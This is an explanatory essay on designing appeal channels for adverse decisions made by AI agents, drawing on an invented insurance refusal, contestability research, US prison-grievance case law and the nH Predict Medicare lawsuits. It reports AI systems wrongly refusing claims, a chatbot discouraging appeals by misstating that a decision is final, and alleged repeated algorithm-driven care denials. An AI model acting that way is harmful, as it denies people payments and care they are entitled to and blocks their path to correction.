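# How to design appeals against decisions made by AI agents

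## What an appeal against an automated decision involves

In an appeal, a person asks an organisation, or someone with power over it, to reconsider a decision and change it. Insurers, tax offices and benefit agencies built their appeal channels long before they used AI, for decisions that their staff made. Many now hand part of this decision-making to AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions on their own, such as refusing a refund or closing an account, as well as give advice. An AI agent can make an adverse decision, one that refuses, ends or reduces something a person wants or has a right to, without any employee looking at the case. The appeal may then be the first time a human reads the file. Researchers often call appeals "contestation", though some also use that word for lawsuits and public campaigns.

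### One refusal, from notice to repair

In an invented case, a pipe bursts in a kitchen, and the homeowner claims €4,000 from her insurer. The insurer's AI agent checks the claim against the household's electricity readings, which are very low, and infers that the house had been empty for more than thirty days. It refuses to pay because the policy excludes water damage in empty houses. In fact, the homeowner had been there all month, and the readings were low because she has solar panels and draws little power from the grid.

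The claimant first needs to be told that the insurer has refused her claim and that she may object. A message that reads only "claim closed" leaves out her right to object and how to use it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, derived the steps of an appeal from public comments on Australia's AI ethics framework (65 of the 116 published submissions touched on the subject). Knowing about the decision and how to appeal it comes before the other steps. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for notice of rights in plain language and clear rules on who may appeal.

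She also needs reasons. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which gives the facts and process behind a decision, from a justification, which gives the norm that makes the decision acceptable. Here the explanation is the low readings and the inference from them, and the justification is the exclusion for empty houses. She can dispute either. But if the insurer writes only that her claim "does not meet the policy terms", she can't know that her solar panels matter, and she may send photographs of the pipe instead.

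Then she files the appeal by form, letter or telephone, usually before a deadline. The Australian submissions called for this pathway to be clear, but none described it in any detail. Interim relief keeps the benefit, account or money in place while the appeal is pending. It would do little for the homeowner, who has not yet received anything, but would greatly help someone whose account the agent has just closed.

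In internal review, the organisation that made the decision reconsiders it. This is practical because the insurer can simply pay. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite older research on procedural justice in which an appeal to the original decision-maker seemed less fair than an appeal to a new one. The outcome can depend heavily on what the reviewer can see. An employee who finds only the entry "unoccupied" in the file will probably confirm the refusal, but may ask about the meter readings if the file includes them. In the scheme of *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the provider of the system therefore cannot take away the reviewer's access to the record.

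If the insurer stands by its refusal, she can try external review, in which a body independent of the decision-maker reconsiders the decision. That body may be a tribunal, a certified dispute body or an ombudsman. An ombudsman is an independent official or body that investigates complaints, usually for free and without court procedure. Courts are expensive for a claim of this size, and they could not handle decisions that software makes by the thousand. In some fields the law also requires a person to try all internal or administrative remedies before going to court (exhaustion), unless the court accepts that those remedies could not have helped (futility).

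If an ombudsman finds for her, somebody still has to pay the €4,000, perhaps with something for the delay. Diakopoulos sets out an idealised process that starts with the discovery of a harm, moves through explanation and argument, and ends with a ruling. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real disputes and treat carrying out a change as a separate stage that takes continued pressure after the initial victory. Organisations in their cases denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted complaint channels or made concessions to gain time. Pi and colleagues picked well-documented, high-impact disputes, so their cases don't show how often an insurer loses an ordinary appeal and then fails to pay.

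Repairing the rule or model is another separate task. The inference that failed for this homeowner will fail for other customers with solar panels, and paying her does nothing for them. Someone has to report the result of her appeal to the people who maintain the rule or model, and they have to change it and, ideally, reopen the other refusals. Without these changes, a working appeals process can even protect a bad system. *Conceptualising Contestability* quotes the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on governments that have pointed to their appeals process "to resist oversight and reform".

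### Appeals and algorithmic recourse

The insurer might instead have told the homeowner that the agent would have approved her claim if her electricity use had been a little higher. Computer scientists call this algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time. It treats the first decision as correct, so it is useless and faintly insulting to someone who was at home all along.

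*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse from appeal by time and trust. A person seeking recourse wants a better decision in the future and cooperates with the decision-maker, whereas a person appealing challenges a past decision and is the organisation's adversary, because the organisation may prefer that nobody find the error. The two therefore need different information. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have brought an interview can go and get one. Learning that a white applicant with the same file would have got the interview gives the applicant nothing to act on, but it does give them strong grounds for appeal. An organisation that chooses which of these facts to disclose has a motive to disclose the one about the internship.

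Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence a person must show to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and they hold that the lower standard is enough for a decision to count as contestable. This matters for the homeowner because a photograph of her roof shows a serious possibility of error but does not prove that she was at home. The insurer holds the data that could settle the point.

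In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) model a lender that approves an applicant when the estimated probability of repayment exceeds a threshold. The decision is "epistemically" wrong if the true probability, given the applicant's real data, falls on the other side of the threshold from the estimate. It is "normatively" wrong if the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, even if the odds looked poor. They prove that common explanation methods, even when combined with sound human intuitions, reveal at most an error somewhere near the applicant's case, so the model can still be right about the applicant.

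Three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. The first is incorrect data, if correcting it would change the result. The second is overruling evidence, which the model never considered, such as the drafts and version history of a student whose work a detector flagged for cheating. The third is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models, built by the same process from the same data, give different results for the same person. If 70 of 100 such models reject a loan applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 of them are wrong, whichever answer is correct. A model drawn from that process therefore has at least a roughly 30% chance of misjudging this applicant, provided that the data are accurate and the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it picked.

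All of this holds decision-makers to their own aims, which is shrewd because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. It doesn't help someone who thinks the aim itself is wrong, such as a customer who really was away for five weeks and considers the empty-house exclusion unfair. Designers of an appeal channel have to decide whether to accept that kind of complaint.

### How many wrong decisions get corrected

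People drop out at every stage of an appeal, and the losses multiply. Among wrong adverse decisions:

*share corrected = share of people told they can appeal × share of those who appeal × share of those who succeed × share of successes carried out*

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an insurer's agent wrongly refuses claims from 10,000 customers. The insurer tells 9,000 of them (90%) that they can appeal. Of those, 900 (10%) appeal, 720 of the appeals (80%) succeed, and the insurer pays 648 of the successful claims (90%). The insurer therefore corrects about 6.5% of the wrong decisions (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9), even though it could truthfully advertise that 80% of appeals succeed.

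The smallest factor, the 10% of people who appeal, limits corrections the most. If reviewers caught every error instead of 80% of them, the share of wrong decisions corrected would rise only to 8.1%. Doubling the share of people who appeal to 20% would raise it to 13%. Even with perfect notice, perfect review and prompt payment, no more than 10% of wrong decisions can be corrected if only 10% of people appeal.

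Where there are two levels of review, the success term depends on how often each reviewer corrects wrong decisions and how many cases reach the second. Suppose internal review corrects half of the wrong decisions it receives, a fifth of the people who lose there go on to external review, and the external reviewer corrects 80% of those decisions. Overall success is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.58. Under automatic forwarding, the organisation sends every case it does not reverse to the external reviewer without the person having to ask. Success then rises to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9, even though neither reviewer is more accurate.

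Few people appeal, for reasons much older than AI. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980–81) describes three steps at which people may drop out: perceiving an injury (naming), seeing it as someone's fault (blaming) and demanding a remedy (claiming). A homeowner who assumes that the insurer must have read the policy correctly drops out at blaming, even if she has been notified of her right to appeal.

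Three rates help estimate how often appeals correct wrong decisions. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the first decision. The implementation rate is the share of successful appeals whose result the organisation carries out. The appeal and overturn rates normally include correct decisions as well as wrong ones, so they can't be used to work out how many wrong decisions go unchallenged. To find that out, an organisation has to recheck a sample of the adverse decisions that nobody appealed.

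### Reading an overturn rate

A high overturn rate may reflect careless first decisions, but the rate also rises when reviews are careful or when people appeal only if they have a strong case. Suppose three insurers each refuse 1,000 claims.

| Insurer | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Appeals against wrong refusals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
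| A: careless agent, careful review | 400 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 360 |
| B: careful agent, only strong cases appealed | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| C: careless agent, cursory review | 400 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 10% | 395 |

A and B have the same overturn rate, but A leaves 360 customers out of pocket and B leaves none. C has the lowest overturn rate but the worst record.

Judges have long disagreed about what a reversal rate shows. *A Study of Appellate Reversals* (Newman, 1992) argues that a rate of about 14% proves nothing about either trial judges or appeal judges. Newman, who had been both, was answering a trial judge who said the rate proved that one group or the other was doing a bad job. In two years of decisions by Newman's own court, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, he found that it had altered the judgment in 491 of 2,025, or 24%. Those 491 were about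 1% of the 38,681 cases that the trial courts had closed in the same years. Most of the reversals depended on debatable points of law. The rate can also change considerably with the definition of a reversal. Official statistics for the same court and period gave a rate of 12%, partly because they counted cases while Newman counted opinions.

Reversal rates for real automated or semi-automated decisions need the same caution. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health research organisation KFF (2026), reports that private Medicare insurers in the United States wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of appealed refusals. Those refusals may have been wrong, or the original requests may have lacked documents.

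### Too few appeals, or too many

Two opposite fears shape most appeal channels: that wronged people will stay away, and that people with no case will bury the reviewers.

There is good evidence that people who appeal are not a random sample. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of property-tax assessment after an algorithmic reform, finds that owners in neighbourhoods with larger minority populations appeal and hire professional help less often. When they do appeal, they win somewhat larger reductions, perhaps because they appeal only when the error is glaring and leave smaller errors unchallenged. In this case, the uneven use of appeals did not undo the reform's gains in fairness.

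*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outsiders blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. In 87% of the cases, the cause was legally fluent text that took little effort to produce. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most of the senders seem to have been ordinary people acting in good faith. The collection cannot establish how much of any surge AI caused, and the strain so far has been moderate.

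In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argues that appeals are an efficient way to find mistakes because the losing party often knows that a mistake occurred, so reviewers need to look at only a fraction of cases. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the condition under which only people who suffered an error appeal. Suppose an appeal is worth R<sub>c</sub> on average to a person who suffered an error and a smaller amount, R<sub>n</sub>, to one who did not. The cost of appealing, c, must then lie between these two values. A fee can raise c if it is too low, and a subsidy can lower it if it is too high.

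With R<sub>c</sub> at €200, R<sub>n</sub> at €25 and a cost c of €10 in time, everyone appeals if there is no fee, and a €50 fee deters only the people with no case. AI writing tools lower c, which on this account brings in weak appeals and also some strong ones that people used to abandon. But c differs from person to person. For someone who must take unpaid leave to assemble the papers, it might be €190, and any fee above €10 keeps her out even though she is right. Stopping baseless appeals from people whose cost is €10 takes a fee above €15, so no single fee can stop them and still let her appeal. The model also works only if people know whether they suffered an error, and a homeowner who was given no reasons for her refusal may not know.

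Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over refused requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email in 2026 after receiving AI-written submissions full of errors and irrelevant references. *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (TheStory.ie, 2026) quotes the staff's messages. One official worried about missing the real argument in a very long appeal, another warned that a compulsory web form could cause accessibility problems, and a third admitted that the office had not yet seen many AI-written appeals. Appellants can still use the form or the post, and each appeal costs €50.

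Schmitz and colleagues found that governments added friction of this general kind in 14 of their 84 cases. Friction is quick to add and usually works, but it burdens poorer and less digitally confident people most. Schmitz and colleagues prefer structured forms, digital identity checks that allow a limit per person, and more capacity to process submissions. Governments have to build most of these before the surge arrives.

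## Prison grievances and the duty to use internal remedies first

A duty to exhaust internal remedies can do more damage than fees and awkward forms, which make an appeal slower or more expensive. Someone who skips the organisation's own procedure, or makes a mistake in using it, may lose the right to go to court at all. The duty is at its strictest for American prisoners, and judges have long argued about how bad an internal remedy must be before people may ignore it.

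### Why courts send people back

John McCarthy, a prisoner at the federal penitentiary in Leavenworth, sued four staff members over his medical and psychiatric care. He wrote on the first page of his complaint that he wanted only money. The lower courts dismissed the case because he had not completed the prison's grievance procedure, which handles prisoners' written complaints. Justice Blackmun, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *McCarthy v. Madigan* (1992), explained the purpose of this exhaustion requirement before deciding whether it applied to McCarthy.

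The duty to use internal remedies first is based partly on respect for the agency. Congress gives an agency a programme to run, so the agency should get the first chance to correct its mistakes, especially where a decision calls for discretion or specialist knowledge. The agency will also struggle to run the programme if everyone ignores its procedure. The duty also saves the courts' time, because some disputes end inside the agency and those that go on may reach the judge with a useful record of the facts. The same reasoning applies to some extent to the homeowner with the burst pipe, since her insurer could learn about the solar panels from one telephone call.

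Against these interests, judges weighed the person's interest in getting to court promptly, and Blackmun identified three situations in which that interest weighs heavily:

- **Using the internal remedy would harm the person's case or the person.** The agency may have no reasonable time limit (in one railway case the wait could have reached ten years), or the person may suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.
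- **The body may be unable to give effective relief.** A Montana bank did not have to ask a county board for a tax refund, because an earlier court decision had left the board powerless to grant one.
- **The body is biased or has already made up its mind.** One prisoner did not have to pursue a review that ended with the Attorney General, who had already argued that the prison had applied its rules to him correctly.

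McCarthy won. The procedure could not award him money. He had 15 days from the incident to file a written complaint, 20 days to appeal against the warden's answer, and 30 days for a final appeal. Blackmun concluded that a prisoner seeking only money had "everything to lose and nothing to gain" from using it. The procedure also produced no formal findings that a court could rely on. Prison officials, perhaps the same ones the prisoner wanted to sue, decided whether he had a valid reason for being late. After he sued, McCarthy tried the procedure for his medical complaint, and the regional office rejected his appeal as late.

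Chief Justice Rehnquist and two colleagues agreed with the result only because the prison's grievance procedure could not award money. They found it strange to count short filing deadlines against a procedure when the Court had so often criticised agencies for being slow. But a filing deadline limits the person who complains, while the wait for an answer depends mostly on the organisation's own deadline. An appeal channel can give people plenty of time to file and still require a quick reply.

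### The Prison Litigation Reform Act

The exceptions in *McCarthy* applied because Congress had not decided whether federal prisoners had to use internal remedies first. For state prisoners, a 1980 law let judges pause a lawsuit for up to 90 days while the prisoner used an internal procedure, if that procedure was "plain, speedy, and effective". Judges could also refuse a pause they considered unjust. In 1996, after a sharp rise in prisoners' lawsuits, Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which removed both the quality standard and the judges' discretion. Prisoners now may not sue over prison conditions under federal law "until such administrative remedies as are available are exhausted".

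Timothy Booth, a prisoner in Pennsylvania, alleged that guards had assaulted him, twisted his handcuffs, thrown cleaning material in his face and denied him treatment. He filed a grievance and lost, and did not use the two further levels of appeal. By the time his case reached the Supreme Court, he wanted only money, which the grievance system could not award. In *Booth v. Churner* (2001), the justices unanimously held that he should have finished the process anyway. They reasoned that the duty to exhaust applied to the process, whatever form of relief the prisoner sought. Congress had also deleted the word "effective" from the statute soon after *McCarthy* relied on it. The process had to be able to provide some relief, such as moving an abusive guard, but not necessarily the relief the prisoner wanted. For prisoners, this removed much of *McCarthy*'s second exception.

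Viet Mike Ngo, who was serving a life sentence in California, lost his case because he missed a deadline. Prison officials put him in segregation over alleged "inappropriate activity" in the chapel and, after his return, barred him from various religious activities. He filed a grievance about six months after the restriction began, and the prison rejected it because the limit was 15 working days. Ngo then argued that he had exhausted his remedies, since none were left. In *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), a U.S. Supreme Court majority disagreed and required "proper exhaustion", which means following the prison's deadlines and other critical procedural rules. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Ngo v. Woodford*, the appeals court then held that he could not sue, and observed that he would have been far too late even if the limit had been two or three times as long.

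In a second grievance, Ngo argued that he was still within the deadline because the restriction was still in force. The prison rejected that grievance too. Deadlines for appealing closed accounts or stopped payments raise the same problem. The harm continues every day, so a deadline counted only from the first day can shut out someone who is still losing money.

### When a remedy is "available"

After these cases, prisoners had almost no protection left except the word "available". Shaidon Blake's case tested it. In 2007 two Maryland guards moved him to a segregation unit, and by his account one of them, James Madigan, punched him repeatedly in the face while the other, Michael Ross, held him. Blake reported the assault the same day. The prison system's Internal Investigative Unit investigated for a year and condemned Madigan's conduct, and a jury later awarded Blake $50,000 against Madigan.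 Ross, however, argued that Blake had never filed a grievance. Blake had assumed the investigation took the place of one.

The appeals court excused this as a reasonable mistake. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ross v. Blake* (2016), Justice Kagan rejected that approach because judges may not add exceptions to a duty Congress has made mandatory. But she also held that a remedy may officially exist yet be unavailable in practice, and described three ways this happens.

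A grievance procedure can be a dead end, with officials unable or consistently unwilling to provide any relief. Maryland's appears to have been one. Wardens routinely dismissed grievances about incidents that the investigative unit was looking into, and some had a rubber stamp made for the purpose. The state's lawyers could not find a case in which a warden had considered the merits of a grievance during such an investigation. If Blake had filed the form that Ross blamed him for not filing, the warden would probably have dismissed it too.

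A procedure also counts as unavailable if it is so opaque that no ordinary prisoner can work out how to use it. A few Maryland prisoners refused to accept the warden's dismissal, took their complaints to the Inmate Grievance Office and got a ruling on the merits. The prisoners' handbook did not explain that this office might hear a complaint the warden would not, and several of the justices were confused by the arrangement. To meet this test, though, a procedure must be essentially "unknowable". If the rules have two reasonable readings, a prisoner has to err on the side of using the procedure.

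Finally, staff can thwart a prisoner through trickery, false information or intimidation. Kyle Richards, a prisoner in Michigan, alleged that a prison employee, Thomas Perttu, had sexually abused him, torn up his grievance forms and threatened to kill him if he filed more. Perttu denied destroying the forms or retaliating.

Kagan expected all of this to be uncommon, because prisons have their own reasons to keep their procedures working. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a proper look at documents it called "scattershot", without finding that Blake's remedies had been unavailable. In *Ross v. Blake: The Gist*, the prisoners' rights lawyer John Boston (2016) notes that the ruling also left open a question on which courts disagreed: whether intimidation must be bad enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness, or need only have deterred the particular prisoner.

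### Who decides whether staff blocked a complaint

Richards's allegation is difficult to prove. Perttu produced a statement from the prison's grievance coordinator that there was no record of such complaints, but there would be no record whether Richards had never complained or Perttu had destroyed the forms. At a video hearing, several witnesses testified that they had seen Perttu destroy them. The magistrate judge did not find the witnesses credible, and the trial court dismissed the case.

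In *Perttu v. Richards* (2025), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Richards was entitled to have a jury decide whether he was excused from exhausting the prison's grievance procedure before suing. His excuse was that his grievance forms had been destroyed, which was also part of his claim that he was retaliated against for filing grievances. When the excuse and the claim overlap like this, a judge who rules on exhaustion first can end the case before any jury hears it. The dismissal formally left Richards free to use the procedure and sue again, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that this is impossible in most cases, because grievance deadlines are often a matter of days and pass long before a court dismisses the suit.

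Justice Barrett and three others dissented. They found nothing in the Act about juries, and thought the constitutional right to one should not depend on how far the facts about the grievance process overlap with the facts of the lawsuit. The majority's rule is fairly narrow. If a clerk loses a form about a leaking cell and the lawsuit concerns only the leak, the prisoner has no right under *Perttu* to have a jury decide what happened to the form.

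### The case for the Act

Defenders of the Act say it helps prisoners with good claims, because a judge who receives too many bad complaints may never find the good one. Senator Orrin Hatch made this argument when he introduced the bill, and said he did not want to prevent "legitimate claims". He also believed that federal judges had gone too far in managing prisons.

In *Woodford*, Justice Alito gave the practical case for making prisoners use the grievance system first. A complaint made within weeks lets staff question witnesses while they still remember the event. A prison can usually settle a problem faster and more cheaply than a court can, and some prisoners drop the matter after going through the process. California's procedure was fairly simple, with a form that asked prisoners to describe the problem and the action they wanted. Prisoners who sue without a lawyer face strict deadlines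 in court anyway. Officials who want an orderly prison have reason to run a system that prisoners trust. Even with the Act in force, prisoners' cases made up between 8.3% and 9.8% of new federal district court filings from 2000 to 2005.

Alito's best argument is that the duty to use the internal procedure has little force without a penalty for breaking its rules. If a late grievance counted as exhaustion, a prisoner who wanted to avoid the procedure could wait for the deadline to pass and then sue.

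Justice Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that judges could dismiss the suits of prisoners who deliberately bypass the procedure and still hear those of prisoners who make an honest mistake or fear retaliation. He wrote that most deadlines were no longer than 15 days, and that in nine states they were between two and five days. He described a prisoner whose appeal failed because he sent the wrong corrections official a letter explaining a delay in copying documents. Stevens suspected that the penalty would do the most harm to good claims, because people who file frivolous complaints tend to file often and learn the rules. Whatever the correct reading of the statute, his design is better because it deals with deliberate evasion, which was Alito's worry, without dismissing the claims of prisoners who make honest mistakes.

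### What happened to the lawsuits

In *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood* (2015), the legal scholar Margo Schlanger used federal court data to compare prisoners' civil rights suits before and after the Act. "Successes" here include wins in court, settlements, and voluntary dismissals, which are often settlements.

| | 1995 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits filed | 39,053 | 26,095 | 22,662 |
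| People in prisons and jails | 1,588,370 | 1,733,150 | 2,229,879 |
| Lawsuits per 1,000 prisoners | 24.6 | 15.1 | 10.2 |
| Successes as a share of judgments | 13.7% | 13.2% | 11.1% |

The filing rate fell by nearly 60%. Whether it had been rising before Congress acted depends on the starting year. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Slamming the Courthouse Door*, a report that calls for repeal, argues that the rate was not rising at the time and had already declined from an earlier peak. In Schlanger's table, the rate was lower in 1995 than in 1981, when it was 29.3, but it had risen from 20.0 in 1991. The prison population also grew, so the number of suits rose by 60% in those four years.

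The success rate fell to 8.4% in 2006 and then recovered somewhat, but it should have risen if the Act had mainly removed weak cases. Her percentages imply roughly 5,350 successful cases among those that ended in 1995 and 2,490 among those that ended in 2012. Successful cases therefore fell by more than half, while unsuccessful cases fell by about 41%.

We can't tell from the figures whether the Act kept out thousands of good claims. The success rate had been falling since 1992, well before the Act. The Act also made cases harder to win once filed, and a strong claim that a judge dismisses over a late grievance counts as a loss. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of merit here, and nobody knows how strong the suits were that prisoners never brought.

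It is also hard to tell from the figures how much the exhaustion rule itself reduced filings, because the same Act made prisoners pay filing fees, capped what their lawyers could recover, limited damages for emotional injury and required advance payment from most prisoners with three dismissed suits. The share of prisoners' cases without a lawyer rose from 83% in 1996 to 95% in 2012. Alito himself thought that screening by judges and the fee rules probably explained the drop in filings. The strict treatment of missed deadlines can explain only a small part of the decline, because the rate had already reached 11.2 in 2001, the year before the first appeals court adopted that treatment. Local conditions mattered as well. Between 1995 and 2012 the rate fell from 101.7 to 12.5 in Iowa, barely changed in California and rose slightly in New York.

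### Questions for other appeal channels

With small changes, the questions that Kagan sent back to the lower court can test the appeal channel of an insurer, a bank or a platform:

- **Can the reviewer change the result, and does that ever happen?** The organisation should be able to show successful appeals of the same kind. If complaints staff can apologise to the homeowner but cannot pay her, or if they confirm whatever the AI agent decided, she has reached a dead end.
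- **Can an ordinary customer find and use the procedure with only the refusal notice to go on?** The organisation can ask a few people to try. It should also check whether staff follow the published instructions, since Maryland's handbook and its wardens did not agree.
- **Can anyone lose, block or discourage an appeal, and would it leave a trace?** The customer should get a dated receipt from a system that the original decision-maker does not control.

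The last question has to change in substance for AI agents. Trickery and intimidation are deliberate, but a chatbot may tell a customer that a decision is final simply because it is wrong about the rules. The customer gives up either way, so it makes sense to ask how the agent affected the appeal rather than what it intended.

A channel can pass these tests if it grants an occasional appeal, its rules are tolerably clear and nobody is threatened. It can still leave most errors in place and set a deadline of a few days. The older approach in *McCarthy* is more useful to a designer because it also covers whether the remedy can provide what the person needs and whether someone inexperienced is likely to miss the deadlines.

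Blackmun based the duty to use internal procedures first largely on respect for agencies to which Congress had given a public task. That reason does not extend to private companies such as online shops, so a duty to use a shop's complaints desk before suing needs another basis, such as a contract or a specific statute. Medicare is a mixed case because its exhaustion rules can cover refusals by private insurers, though courts sometimes waive those rules.

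Prisons and companies also have different incentives. The justices relied on prison officials' interest in keeping order, which a working grievance system serves. A company may care about its reputation, but it also keeps the €4,000 when a customer gives up. Unlike prisoners, customers can go elsewhere, but changing insurers doesn't help with a claim the old insurer has already refused. Richards could also sue over the torn-up forms themselves because the Constitution restrains prison staff as agents of the state, but it generally gives customers no similar claim against a private company that deletes a complaint.

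The practical argument for internal remedies does carry over, because a firm can often fix its own mistake quickly. That justifies a short wait before outside review, like the 90-day pause in the 1980 law, but not ending someone's claim because they filled in the wrong form. British financial firms, for example, generally have eight weeks to answer a complaint, after which the customer can go to the ombudsman even without an answer.

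## The nH Predict lawsuits over repeated insurance denials

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, requires patients to complete several levels of appeal before they can sue. This exhaustion rule can apply even when a private insurer denied the care. In two lawsuits, patients say they could never have completed these appeals because their insurers issued a new denial each time they won one.

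### Private Medicare plans and nH Predict

People who qualify for Medicare can choose a private Medicare Advantage plan instead of the public one. An insurer runs the plan under a contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare. These plans cover post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation someone needs after a serious illness or injury, often following a hospital stay. The insurer decides before or during treatment whether to pay, so it can deny coverage while a patient is still in a nursing home. She must then pay for the care herself or go without it.

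Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, Lokken's estate sued the insurer, its parent company UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth, a subsidiary that reviews claims for post-acute care. Customers of Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, brought a very similar case the next month.

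Both lawsuits concern nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. The plaintiffs allege that the insurers followed these estimates over the advice of the patients' own doctors, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. nH Predict produces an estimate that people then act on, so it is not an AI agent. An agent that could also send the denial would make repeated denials much easier to issue.

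### Four levels of appeal, and how a patient can go round in circles

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* describes four levels of appeal:

1. A Quality Improvement Organization, which is independent of the insurer, reviews the denial.
2. The same organisation reconsiders the case if the patient asks.
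3. An administrative law judge hears the case.
4. The Medicare Appeals Council gives the final decision, after which the patient can go to court.

This appeal route starts with an outside reviewer, unlike the prison grievance systems. The plaintiffs mainly object to what the insurer does after that reviewer sides with the patient.

The plaintiffs allege two practices. In the first, a patient wins an appeal, the insurer and naviHealth ask for updated medical records, and a new denial follows, which the patient has to appeal from the first level again. Sharon Merkley, one of the Humana plaintiffs, says she received seven denials of the same care within 30 days while she kept winning her appeals, and five more after another hospital stay a month later. In the second, the insurer pays the few claims that get close to the end of the appeals process. The Appeals Council then never issues the final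 decision that the patient needs in order to sue, so no court examines how the insurer uses nH Predict.

A patient with a strong case can still lose coverage if the insurer keeps issuing denials. Suppose she has a 90% chance of winning each appeal and the insurer issues another denial after each win. Her chance of winning seven in a row is 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%. If she is ill and has only an 80% chance of managing to appeal each time, her chance of overturning all seven denials falls to (0.9 × 0.8)<sup>7</sup>, or about 10%, even though reviewers would still overturn 90% of the denials that were appealed.

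The Lokken plaintiffs allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals. This figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, so the online posts that call it nH Predict's error rate are mistaken. Potter notes that the plaintiffs also put the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%, far below the roughly 12% of denials that he says are appealed in private Medicare plans in general. If the plaintiffs' figures are right and each patient received one denial, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

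Patients also have to decide whether to appeal before they know much about why their coverage is ending. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes CMS rules under which a nursing home notifies the patient when covered services are ending, but only patients who appeal get the detailed explanation. The Humana plaintiffs say that employees refused patients' requests for their nH Predict reports.

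A new denial soon after a successful appeal can be legitimate. Medicare pays for a nursing home stay only while the patient needs skilled care every day, and someone who needs it on day 20 may not need it on day 30. UnitedHealth Group says its periodic reviews comply with federal rules. Whether a repeated denial is justified depends on whether anything about the patient has changed, and Merkley alleges that her repeated denials had no factual basis.

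### The February 2025 ruling in Lokken

UnitedHealth asked Judge John Tunheim to dismiss the case because no plaintiff had finished the appeals process. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they are enough for the case to proceed. Tunheim therefore did not decide whether UnitedHealth had used nH Predict to deny care or had trapped anyone in repeated appeals. The Kentucky judge in the Humana case also assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

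Tunheim first asked whether the exhaustion rule applied. The rule covers every claim that arises under the Medicare Act, including a claim under another law that is "inextricably intertwined" with a decision about benefits. The plaintiffs argued that they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions. He held that the rule applied anyway, because their underlying complaint was that they had lost coverage.

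The rule has two parts. Presentment means that the patient must have submitted a claim for benefits, and no judge can waive it. All the plaintiffs had done this. A judge can, however, waive the duty to complete the appeals. To decide whether to do so, Tunheim used three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), two Supreme Court cases about disability benefits:

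- **Is the claim collateral, meaning separate from the claim for benefits?** Tunheim said no. He found it hard to imagine a claim that arose under the Medicare Act and was also wholly separate from the benefits.
- **Would waiting cause irreparable harm?** The test is whether a later payment could repair the damage. The plaintiffs alleged that some patients went without care and then got worse or died, which no payment can undo.
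- **Would finishing the appeals be futile?** If each win brought a new denial and the insurer paid off the last few cases, the appeals could neither correct errors nor give the courts a useful record.

Tunheim waived the exhaustion requirement even though the patients had not met the first factor. The federal appeals court above him had joined the factors with "and" in one case and "or" in another, so it was unclear whether patients had to meet all three. He relied on *Bowen*, in which the Supreme Court warned against applying the factors mechanically. He also rejected UnitedHealth's argument that judges could waive exhaustion only for constitutional claims.

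The harm factor gives insurers a reason to offer interim relief. In an earlier case, the same court found no irreparable harm because benefits continued during the appeal. An insurer that kept paying for the nursing home until the appeal ended would have a much better argument for making patients finish it.

The futility finding is more convincing for repeated denials than for late payments. A patient gains very little from winning an appeal if she receives another denial a few days later. But if her insurer pays in full before the last hearing, she has recovered her money, so the appeal was slow but useful to her. It was futile only as a way to get a ruling on the insurer's methods. That is a good reason to let a court review those methods, but only if one believes appeals should do more than settle individual bills.

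### A different route in Barrows v. Humana

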